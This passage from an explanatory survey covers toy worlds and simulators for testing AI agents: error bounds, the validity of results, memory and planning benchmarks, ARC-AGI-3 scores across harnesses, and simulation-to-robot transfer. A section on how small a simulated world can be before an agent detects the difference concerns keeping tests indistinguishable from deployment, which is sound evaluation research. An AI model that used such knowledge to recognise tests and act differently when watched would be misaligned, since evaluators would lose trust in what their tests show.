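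When the same policy runs in both worlds from the same state, the reward may be off by up to e on each step. Later steps are discounted, so these errors add up to at most e + γe + γ²e + …, which is e / (1 − γ). The second term arises because, after one step, up to d/2 of the probability may be in the wrong state. Every state has a value between 0 and R / (1 − γ), the return from earning R forever. At worst, the misplaced probability has moved from a state with the maximum value to one with value 0, an error of d/2 × R / (1 − γ). This error is multiplied by γ because it takes effect one step later. The same error can occur on every later step, and adding up the discounted errors divides by 1 − γ a second time.

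With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and no reward error, the greatest possible value is 100, and the formula gives a maximum error of 4,950 times d. That is 4.95 for d = 0.001, a door that sticks once in 2,000 tries, and 49.5 for d = 0.01, a door that sticks once in 200. Beyond a d of about 0.02, the maximum exceeds 100 and no longer restricts the error. Reward errors have a much smaller effect, since an e of 0.01 can change the value by at most 1.

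The guarantee becomes weaker as tasks get longer. A discount factor of γ makes roughly the next 1 / (1 − γ) steps count, so 0.9 stands for about ten steps and 0.999 for about a thousand. The greatest possible value grows in proportion to this length, while the error from transitions grows with its square. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that part of this growth comes from the proof. The usual argument charges for a new wrong turn on every step, even for runs that have already gone wrong, and can end up misplacing more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the two worlds' distributions over states still overlap. At least 1 − d/2 of the overlap survives each step, and for rewards between 0 and 1 this leads to a bound of

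1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − e) / (1 − γ(1 − d/2)).

For γ = 0.99, this bound allows an error of 4.72 when d is 0.001 and 33.1 when d is 0.01. With d = 0.01 and no reward error, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Discount factor | Greatest possible value | Error allowed by the simulation lemma | Error allowed by the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
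| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,995 | 833 |

No better bound is possible from e and d alone, because Lobel and Parr construct two worlds that differ by exactly this much. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1. In the other, the agent has a probability of d/2 at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. The worst omission from a toy world is therefore a rare, irreversible event.

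In the robot's house, two errors with the same d can have very different effects on value. With γ = 0.99, a bedroom door that sticks once in 200 tries lowers the value of that bedroom from 98.01 to about 98.005. If the robot instead had a one in 200 chance on every step of falling down a staircase and breaking, a value of 100 would drop to about 67. Toy worlds usually leave out interventions from outside their rules, and some of those, such as someone selling the robot, would end its rewards permanently, like the fall.

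Researchers often want to train a policy in the toy world and then use it in the target. According to Lobel and Parr, the policy's loss compared with the best policy for the target is at most twice the bound on the error in value. The factor is two because the toy world may make the chosen policy look better than it is and the best policy look worse, each by as much as the bound.

*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the largest transition error with an average, weighted by how often the policy meets each situation in the approximate world. A mistake about the cellar adds nothing to that average if the robot never goes there. A researcher can run the policy in the toy world, note where it goes, and check only those transitions against the target. But the result holds only for that policy. More training may send the robot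 to the cellar, especially if the toy world makes the cellar look better than it is.

All these bounds depend on e and d, which nobody can measure from the toy world alone because they describe how it differs from the target. Measuring them takes a lot of work. If a real door opens 6,000 times in a row, one can be about 95% confident that it sticks less than once in 2,000 tries, but that covers only one action in one state. The lemma also assumes that both worlds have the same states. A grid of 25 squares and a real kitchen don't, so someone first has to decide which kitchen scenes correspond to which square. Lobel and Parr mention bisimulation metrics, which combine reward and transition errors into one number and can compare worlds whose states are entirely different, but computing these also requires knowledge of both worlds. Roboticists often skip the calculation and run the policy on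 the physical robot to measure the drop in performance, called the reality gap. The lemma is therefore more useful for explaining which errors are dangerous than for certifying any particular toy world.

### How small a convincing world can be

A tester may want an agent to behave in a sandbox exactly as it would outside. Matching the rewards is not enough, because the agent might react to something else it observes. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how small a simulated world can be without the agent being able to tell the difference. The title refers to a thought experiment about a brain in a vat, which receives plausible signals from a computer and may be unable to tell that it has no body.

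Their answer starts from an interface, which they define as the actions the agent can take, the outcomes it can observe (including any reward), and the probability of each sequence of outcomes given each sequence of actions. Any simulated world that produces the right interface can stand in for the original, even if it works very differently inside. For example, a test of a simple robot does not have to include the quantum physics of the whole planet or places the robot cannot reach.

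Rosas and colleagues give the example of a robot with a deck of 13 cards. The robot can move the front card to the back or shuffle the deck, and it can see only the colour of the top card. A complete simulation would need a state for each of the 13! (about 6.2 billion) orders of the cards. Rosas and colleagues argue that counting the red and black cards the robot has seen since the last shuffle is enough, which takes roughly 13² = 169 states.

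A simulation that keeps only the counts is not quite enough. After 13 moves without a shuffle, the first card is back on top and the colours repeat in the same order, so a robot with a good memory could tell this simulation from the complete one. A simulation that stores the colours in order would avoid this problem and needs at most 16,383 states, about 380,000 times fewer than the complete one, so a small simulation can still stand in for the large one.

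The general method is bisimulation again, with observed outcomes in place of rewards. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging equivalent states never changes the interface. They also explain why merging may not produce the smallest possible world. Suppose one hidden state behaves exactly like a coin toss between two others. It is redundant, since the simulation could toss the coin instead, but merging cannot remove it because it is not equivalent to either of them. In harder cases, the redundant states can be removed only by allowing negative "probabilities". Allowing them always makes a smallest model possible, and that model still gives correct probabilities for everything the agent observes. But its hidden states no longer form a history that a tester could sample or follow to see what happened inside the world.

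Another kind of model keeps only what one could know from the past. It merges two histories of actions and outcomes if they lead to the same predictions for every future course of action. The result, called an ε-transducer, is the smallest model of this kind, and it is unique apart from the names of its states. An agent that predicts as well as possible must eventually distinguish between the same histories, whatever model it started with. The ε-transducer is therefore useful for studying what an agent could learn through its interface, although it may have more states than the model with negative probabilities.

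A tester who has seen something go wrong may also want to trace the world's states backwards to find where the problem began. This works only if the tester can determine each earlier state from the state that followed and the action taken between them. That isn't possible with the deck, because shuffling loses the earlier order. If the robot could move the back card to the front instead, every move would be reversible. When a world can't be traced backwards, a tester can still calculate which earlier states were likely, given what the agent did and observed. No single model is best for all of these purposes. The smallest one may be impossible to interpret, and there may be no model that a tester can trace backwards.

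These results hold for agents of any intelligence. Being cleverer would not help a robot that sees only colours detect the smaller deck, but a robot that could read the numbers on the cards could detect it even if it were otherwise stupid. How large a world must be to convince an agent therefore depends on what the agent can observe and do. A language agent that can open any web page has a huge interface, and what it has already read makes the outside world even harder to hide.

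Rosas and colleagues assume perfect reconstruction of the interface and leave approximate versions to future work. Their method also starts from the target's interface, or from a complete model that produces it. One can write this down for a deck of cards but not for a hospital ward, so the theorems show how far one could compress a world one already understood.

### Internal, construct and external validity

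Most experiments in toy worlds come without proof that the world matches its target, so researchers have to argue that their results also hold in the target. The social sciences have a vocabulary for such arguments. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies that vocabulary to a closely related problem. Most researchers cannot afford to train a large AI model many times, so they experiment on small models and hope that the results carry over.

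Suppose researchers let an agent buy a kettle 400 times in the mock shop with three kettles, one of them mislabelled. In half of the runs, chosen at random, they add a sentence to its instructions telling it to check the specifications before paying. The agent buys the mislabelled kettle in 60 of the 200 ordinary runs and 20 of the 200 runs with the added sentence. (The numbers are invented.) A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the result has what König and colleagues call statistical validity.

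Internal validity concerns whether the extra sentence caused the difference. Here we know it did, because the researchers chose at random which runs would include the sentence and changed nothing else. If they had done the runs without it in spring and the runs with it in summer, after an update to the agent, they could not have told whether the sentence or the update caused the difference. Toy worlds are very good for internal validity because a researcher can reset everything and change one thing at a time.

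Construct validity concerns whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. If the mislabelled kettle always comes first in the list, an agent that skips the first item for some unrelated reason will look careful, and the researchers might wrongly report that the sentence made it more careful. König and colleagues give a real example from privacy research. To find out how much private text a model memorises during its original training, researchers often train a finished model further on that text. The further training usually goes over the text several times, while the original training typically goes over it once, so these experiments tend to overestimate how much leaks.

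A finding has external validity if it also holds outside the setting of the experiment. König and colleagues define the effect of a change as the average outcome with it minus the average outcome without it, and require this effect to be the same in the small setting and in the target. This requirement is strict. In the mock shop, the extra sentence lowers the rate of bad purchases by 20 percentage points. If the agent buys the wrong kettle only 8% of the time in real shops without the sentence, adding it can lower that rate by at most 8 points.

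König and colleagues acknowledge that construct and external validity can be hard to separate. Their rule is that external validity is about the same question in another setting, while construct validity is about whether the experiment addresses the intended question. If the sentence works in the mock shop but fails in a real one, the experiment lacks external validity. If the sentence never had anything to do with carefulness, the experiment lacks construct validity, even within the mock shop.

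Small models have a mixed record as stand-ins for large ones. König and colleagues describe one success in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a language model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power. Such predictions have worked well for a model's error in predicting text, but less reliably for its scores on particular tasks. They may also fail when the mixture of training data changes.

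Experiments with small models cannot by themselves show that the results hold for large ones, so someone has to run at least some experiments at the larger scale. The same must be true of toy worlds. A result that appears in ten different grids and mazes doesn't depend on the layout of any one of them. But all ten may lack something the large world has, such as a person who can interrupt the agent, and then their agreement is no evidence of what happens when people do interrupt it. Researchers don't need to check every finding in the large world, though. If a kind of toy world has correctly predicted the results of several expensive experiments, it deserves some trust on the next similar question.

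### Four conclusions and what they require

How much a toy world has to resemble its target depends on the conclusion being drawn. Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, sorts abstract models of social problems by whether they reproduce a phenomenon, explain it or suggest an intervention. For toy worlds, it is useful to distinguish four kinds of conclusion: that something can happen, why it happens, which of two methods is better, and how often or how strongly it will happen.

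One run is enough to show that something can happen in a toy world. It also disproves any general claim that such a thing never happens, provided the claim covers the toy world. For example, a single maze in which an agent trained with a correct reward learns the wrong goal refutes the claim that such agents always learn the intended one, however little the maze resembles a workplace. To conclude that the same thing can happen in a particular target, one must also assume that the target has the conditions that produced it and nothing that would prevent it.

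A very small world can be an advantage because it shows how little a phenomenon requires. Physicists use toy models this way. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, writes that they may reveal the minimal requirements for a property to appear, and his main example is the Ising model of magnetism. The model is a lattice of points that are either "up" or "down" and interact only with their neighbours. On a two-dimensional lattice, this is enough to make magnetisation vanish at a critical temperature, so that effect doesn't depend on the detailed structure of real atoms.

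A negative result in a toy world is much weaker evidence. In 1925, Ernst Ising solved the Ising model of magnetism for a single line of points. He found no magnetic order at any temperature above absolute zero, and wrongly concluded that there would be none in three dimensions either. A single line of points was too simple to show the effect. König and colleagues make the same point about abilities that appear only in models above a certain size, which experiments on smaller models cannot reveal. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, reports a similar worry in her field, where many believe that consciousness requires the complexity that toy models leave out. So if agents never deceive one another in a toy village, this may only mean that they have too little to gain from deception there.

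Toy worlds are particularly good for studying why something happens, because a researcher can remove one ingredient and see whether the effect goes away. Albantakis places toy models between realistic simulations, which can become too opaque to understand, and thought experiments, which usually lack a working mechanism. But the same effect may have a different cause in the system the toy world represents. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a toy model of foxes and rabbits, the populations rise and fall just because the foxes eat the rabbits. Real rabbit numbers may rise and fall because of disease or weather. Applying the toy world's explanation to the real system therefore requires the extra premise that the same mechanism is at work in both.

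One way to support this premise is to derive another prediction from the mechanism and check whether it holds in the target. In the Lotka–Volterra model, for example, the fox population peaks after the rabbit population. If foxes peak first in a real valley, some other mechanism is probably involved.

A background theory can also support using a small world in place of a large one. Albantakis takes up a distinction from the philosophy of science between embedded toy models, which belong to an established theory, and autonomous ones, which are largely independent of any theory. The Ising model is embedded in statistical mechanics, which helps explain why so many details of real magnets don't matter near the critical temperature. The fox and rabbit equations are autonomous. Toy worlds in AI seem to be somewhere in between. Bisimulation and the simulation lemma belong to a good theory of which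 policy is best in an MDP, but there is no comparably established theory of what a large neural network will learn from a given training environment, which is the subject of many of the most interesting experiments.

A toy world can show which of two methods is better even if it gets both scores wrong, as long as the same method is also better in the target. If the extra sentence in the shopping agent's instructions cuts mistakes from 30% to 10% in the mock shop and from 8% to 5% in real shops, the sentence is still worth adding.

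Even this weaker premise can fail. Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods on the Cliff Walking grid while the agent makes a random move 10% of the time. Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls off. Sarsa takes the random moves into account and learns a longer route away from the edge, so it scores better during training. Once the random moves stop, the shorter route is better. Which method ranks higher on the same grid therefore depends on whether the score is measured during or after training. König and colleagues report that, for small language models, changing other training settings can also reverse the conclusion about which training data is better. A researcher who wants to recommend a method should vary the settings that are likely to differ in the target and check whether the ranking holds.

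**How often or how strongly it will happen.** This conclusion requires the most, because the toy world has to match the target in everything that affects the frequency, including how often the relevant situations come up. McKenzie contrasts toy models with effective theories, which also leave out detail but represent reality accurately at their own scale. For example, an engineer can use the theory of elasticity to calculate how far a beam will bend without considering its atoms. Predicting frequency requires a model that is accurate in this way, or one of the guarantees discussed above with a small measured error.

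In the mock shop, the agent bought the mislabelled kettle in 30% of the ordinary runs, but the researchers had decided that one kettle in three would be mislabelled. With ten correctly labelled kettles on the shelf, the rate would probably have been lower. Data from real shops can partly correct for such choices. Suppose a survey found a mislabelled kettle in 2% of searches, and the agent still bought it 30% of the time when there was one. The agent would then make the mistake in 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6% of purchases. But the 30% would still come from a shelf of three kettles, with a wrong label that the researchers wrote.

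## Testing an ability in unfamiliar small worlds

The agent in the mock shop may buy the mislabelled kettle because it never read the specifications or because it forgot them before paying. The shop test doesn't separate these two weaknesses. To test memory alone, a designer can build a smaller world in which success depends on nothing else.

### One bit of memory

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by Osband and colleagues at DeepMind, introduced bsuite, a collection of such worlds. Its simplest memory test lasts N steps. On the first step the agent sees a cue, either +1 or −1, and after that it sees only a countdown. On the last step it earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the cue and −1 otherwise. Its earlier actions have no effect. The researchers vary N from 1 to 100 and keep everything else the same.

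The best policy is obvious and always earns 1. An agent that guesses earns 0 on average. One that is right with probability q averages q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, so an average return of 0.2 means it is right 60% of the time. A network that carries no information from one step to the next can only guess once the cue has gone, however long it trains. In the published tests, an agent with a recurrent network, which does carry information between steps, did much better but still failed at long delays. A companion test fixes the delay and increases the number of cues, so the two tests measure separately how long an agent can remember and how much.

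Even a test this simple can be misread. A network capable of holding a cue for 100 steps may still fail, because training has to connect the final reward with something that happened 100 steps earlier. The network would then have failed at learning rather than memory. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. One remedy is to train the agent on short delays and test it on long ones.

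Another bsuite world tests exploration. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and moves down one row on every step, going either left or right. Only an agent that goes right every time reaches the treasure, but each step to the right carries a small penalty, so an agent that follows its early rewards learns to go left. In a grid of 20 rows, an agent that moves at random finds the treasure about once in a million runs. As the grid grows, the random agent's chance of success falls very quickly, while an agent that deliberately tries what it has not yet tried needs much less extra time.

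In a small grid, a program can find the best policy by listing every state the agent can reach, noting where each action leads, and working backwards from the goal. Researchers can then compare the agent's score with the best possible score, so a low score on a hard grid doesn't count as a failure if no policy could have done better.

### Memorised levels and new ones

An agent trained in a single maze may have learned how to find exits or just a list of moves, such as right, right, up, right. Both policies earn the same return in that maze, however many times the agent runs it, but a run in a second maze would probably show which one it learned.

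Procedural generation, in which a program makes many different levels from random seeds, provides as many second mazes as a researcher wants. The agent trains on some seeds and the researcher tests it on others. The generalisation gap is then

average return on the training levels − average return on new levels from the same generator.

A large gap between an agent's scores in its training worlds and in unfamiliar ones is a sign of memorising. A small gap is a sign that the ability carries over only if both scores are high, since an agent that moves at random has no gap either.

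Before 2018, researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same Atari games, so a high score could reflect memorisation. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI measured this problem in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They wrote CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past pits and monsters to reach a coin, and trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. The agent trained on 100 levels completed nearly all of them but only about two-thirds of new ones. This gap remained substantial until agents had about 4,000 training levels, and it was still measurable at 16,000. A larger network narrowed the gap, as did standard methods for reducing memorisation, such as randomly altering the images during training.

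Some levels are easy enough to complete by running right and jumping often, which helps explain how an agent that had memorised its levels could still reach two-thirds. An agent can partly memorise its levels, combining a rough general method with exact recall of the hard places.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues extended the experiment to the 16 games of their Procgen benchmark, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels before they scored about as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. The training score often rose as the number of levels grew, so variety could help even on levels the agent had seen. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent reached each level only by completing those before it. These agents got steadily further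 during training and appeared to be mastering the games, but most of this competence disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order.

New seeds change only the features that the generator varies. CoinRun always puts the coin at the right-hand end, so even a perfect score on new levels cannot show whether an agent has learned to reach the coin or just to go right. Other researchers later moved the coin to find out. The gap between scores on training levels and new levels also doesn't measure transfer to another kind of task.

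More recent work has tried to change how agents handle new levels rather than giving them more levels to train on. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on grid worlds, 50 of them in one set of experiments, and tested them on unseen worlds that included difficulties not used in training, which is a harder test than new seeds alone. Agents generalised better when they planned with only the relevant parts of the grid in view. Many planning agents generate a target situation and then steer towards it, and Zhao found that most accept any target they generate, including impossible ones, such as standing beyond a wall that has no door. Adding a component that learned to reject impossible targets significantly improved several kinds of agent.

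In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) did away with the training levels. They gave a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running the model GPT-6 Astra, the source code of a toy world and had it write a program to play there. The agent could revise the program after trial runs, but the final test used new seeds whose results it never saw. The finished program ran without help from the language model. In worlds that included the grid collection MiniGrid, such programs matched or beat conventional reinforcement learning with far less experience, and some worked without any trial runs.

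A low gap means something different here because a CoinRun agent has to infer what its levels have in common, whereas the coding agent can read it in the generator's code. The new seeds therefore test whether the program handles everything the generator can produce, which is a test of programming rather than of learning by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues also compare programs written with and without access to the source code. For MiniGrid, this comparison may understate how much access matters, because the collection has been public for years and the model could well have been trained on its code.

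### Stacking blocks under other names

New levels are a poor way to test whether a language model is relying on memory, because its training text may contain thousands of similar levels. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues therefore changed the words in *PlanBench* (2023), a set of planning tests that includes the old problem of rearranging blocks on a table. The model reads the rules for picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking blocks, then writes a sequence of moves that leads from one arrangement to another. A program checks the plan move by move, so any plan that works counts as correct.

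In the disguised version, called Mystery Blocksworld, "attack" means to pick a block up, "overcome" means to stack it on another, and "craves" means that one block is on another. The rules and solutions are otherwise the same. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well because it doesn't use the meanings of the words. If a language model scores lower on the disguised version, the drop therefore can't come from harder planning problems.

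Early models did far worse when the names in a problem were disguised. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that Llama 3.1 405B, the best standard language model they tested, solved 62.6% of 600 problems with ordinary names and 0.8% with disguised ones. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers, solved 97.8% with ordinary names and 52.8% with disguised ones.

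The everyday meanings of words like "attack" may have confused the model, but they can't fully explain its drop in score, because o1-preview's score fell further, to 37.3%, when the words were replaced with random strings of letters. Random strings are also harder to keep track of, for people as well as models, so part of the drop may reflect that difficulty rather than dependence on familiar examples.

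Language models had become better at planning by late 2025. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) that GPT-5 solved about as many problems as a strong conventional planner across several planning domains. Disguising the names still lowered the scores of all the language models they tested, though by less than earlier studies had reported. The effect may be smaller still for later models. Disguised names are a limited kind of novelty, because the model still receives a complete list of the rules.

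### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that also withholds the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, built it from small turn-based games that its own studio made for the purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The foundation tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply.

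A player therefore has to explore, work out the rules from what happens, guess the goal, and plan a way to reach it. The games rely on ideas the designers expect everyone to have, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and inside differs from outside. They use no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go". The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

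The designers also made it unlikely that a player could win by luck. A program explores the states of a level and the moves between them, then calculates or bounds the chance that random play wins. The limit is generally 1 in 10,000, but a higher chance is acceptable in an introductory level. In the first level of one game, it is exactly 1 in 355.

The foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden to guard against memorising. Half of the hidden games are for testing models through their makers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks, and the other half are for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so they are a stricter test than new seeds from the same generator.

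The foundation had reason to be careful. Its two earlier benchmarks used static puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on such puzzles, it gave the model the grids as plain numbers and did not mention the benchmark or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained many puzzles of this type.

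### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 measures how many actions a player needs, compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that needs a actions earns

min(1.15, (h / a)²)

for that level, and nothing if it doesn't finish. This is how *Schema* (2026), which describes a system that writes programs to model unknown environments, states the formula. (The foundation's own equation caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow about 132%, but its text gives 115% as the maximum.) Time spent thinking costs nothing.

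Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. Suppose an agent completes three of the five levels, the first with as many actions as the baseline, the second with twice as many and the third with four times as many. Its score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1/4 + 3 × 1/16) / 15 = 11.25%.

If it had matched the baseline on all three, it would have scored 6/15, or 40%. That is also the most anyone can score with two levels unfinished, because a cap prevents exceptional speed on some levels from making up for others. The final score is the average over all games.

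Because of the squaring, an agent that completes every level with twice the human number of actions scores only 25%. ARC Prize ends a level once the agent has used five times the median human number of actions, so an agent that finishes just before the cutoff gets about 4% for that level.

The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed all of it. The average person does much worse, because many give up or take detours. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. To score 100%, an agent must do about as well on every level as the median of the people who completed it, which no single person had to do across the whole set.

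### From 0.50% to 62.7%

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the hidden games, according to the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. Matching the human baseline on only the introductory level of a five-level game earns 6.7%, so the models were hardly getting past the introductory levels. Two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

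The scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in early July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model on 24 July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. It passes each frame to the model, sends the model's action back to the game, and determines what the model can still see of earlier turns. OpenAI had drawn attention to the harness in July, after looking into why a model that could finish long commercial games did so badly on small puzzles. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them,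 so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both things, keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it, which it calls compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. But it was disputed whether the official test had treated the providers alike, since OpenAI's model may have run through an older interface without features that Claude's interface already had. Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in July may therefore be partly due to how the test was run.

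For Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning and uses compaction. The hidden games were the same, and so was the range of settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
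| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The games stay the same and only the model's access to its past varies, so this is close to a memory test like the one in bsuite. How much Astra reasons on each turn hardly matters when it keeps its own thoughts, but more reasoning helps a great deal when it loses them, presumably because it has to reconstruct the game repeatedly. Oddly, it does better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then does its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

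### Two readings of the same model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the 99.9% score and says it reaches the limit of what the benchmark can measure. In July, OpenAI had already argued that a test never measures a model alone and that developers should test with the settings real products use. ARC Prize now publishes scores from both harnesses, which it believes measure different things. The Standard score compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory tools its maker designed for it.

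Scores from the two versions of the test are not comparable. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower figure came from the standard test. On the standard test, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

ARC Prize's case for the Standard harness is stronger for ranking models than for comparing a model with people. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter probably comes closer to the conditions they played under. With the adapter, at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing far more exploration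 than people even after they could finish the games. It now says that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays within the human range.

The 62.7% score therefore measures both the ability to learn an unfamiliar game and the ability to write notes good enough to continue from. Astra wrote unusually dense notes, inventing a shorthand for each game that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves came next. The 99.9% score depends much less on such notes, so it is better evidence about the ability to explore, infer rules and plan. Neither score measures how much money was spent. The 55 games cost about $475 each in the best Standard run and $340 in the best Provider Adapter run, while a human attempt cost about $13 before bonuses.

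Harnesses can also contain much less general help. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on public games the researchers had not seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness generalised poorly because its designers had fitted it to particular games. Retaining a model's reasoning is more general, because it adds no information about any game and is useful for almost any long task.

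Although the games are hidden, a company could still generate thousands of similar ones and train a model on them, so that each hidden game would be a new example of a familiar type. The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether it happened here. If it did, inferring the rules of an unseen game would still be an achievement, but it would be weaker evidence of how the model would handle situations that nobody had thought to practise.

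*DiG-bench* (2026) tests models on text games with hidden rules and on games with the rules supplied. Comparing the results helps separate discovering rules from using them, which a single ARC-AGI-3 score combines. Text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games were also written to test how much of that benchmark's difficulty is visual and spatial. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than the models, which suggests that some of their lead came from seeing the grid. However, the text versions could not copy the logic exactly, because some of the puzzles are spatial by nature.

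ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. It notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most real situations. By the standards of the earlier sections, the result shows that a model can learn unfamiliar rules from experience within a small closed world. It doesn't measure how often the same model would succeed in an office, where actions have delayed effects and other people change the situation.

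The leading models now score so close to 100% that the benchmark can barely distinguish them. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Since it gives GPT-6's score as 99.95% rather than 62.7%, the new scores probably also come from runs with the providers' own memory tools. Smaller models still fail. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves 96.5% of the static puzzles in the first ARC benchmark and 81.7% of those in the second, but scores 2.55% on the games.

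## From simulation to physical robots

Robotics is where researchers can most directly check a simulation's predictions, because a simulated robot has a real counterpart. An ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't represent any particular place, so it has no real version in which to test an agent. With a robot, researchers can copy the policy from simulation onto a physical machine, set the same task and count the successes. The reality gap is the policy's score in simulation minus its score on hardware, unlike the generalisation gap, which compares two sets of simulated levels.

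### Where the gap comes from

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a policy to turn a block in the palm of a five-fingered robot hand. Each time the block reached its target orientation, the hand got a new target. All the training took place in a simulator that the researchers called a rough approximation.

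The simulator modeled some of the hand's physics incorrectly. Motors in the real hand pull on tendons, while the simulator applied force directly at the joints. Real fingertips give a little when they press on something, but the simulated ones were rigid. Friction is also difficult because even a simulator with the right equations needs a number for how slippery each surface is.

Sensors and motors add other errors. The hand's touch sensors measure the pressure of a fluid in a small balloon inside the fingertip, and this pressure also changes with temperature and weather. The motion-capture system that tracked the fingertips sometimes lost a marker. Commands take time to arrive, and a motor with some slack turns slightly before the joint moves.

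The simulator also leaves out some events entirely. On the real hand, the edge of an object sometimes got caught in a screw hole, but the simulated hand had no screw holes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* collects similar stories from companies. One walking robot could handle almost every floor, but not a carpet with extremely high friction. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always went to the nearest robot. Real people didn't, and this difference, which had nothing to do with physics, greatly affected how well the company's algorithms worked.

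### Training in many simulators at once

Andrychowicz and colleagues could not remove all these errors, so they trained the policy in a large number of simulators that were wrong in different ways. This method, domain randomisation, has four steps:

1. The researchers choose the properties they are unsure about and a range of values for each.
2. At the start of every episode, the program draws a new value from each range and keeps it until the episode ends.
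3. A single policy trains across all these episodes, without being given the values.
4. The researchers run the finished policy on the robot.

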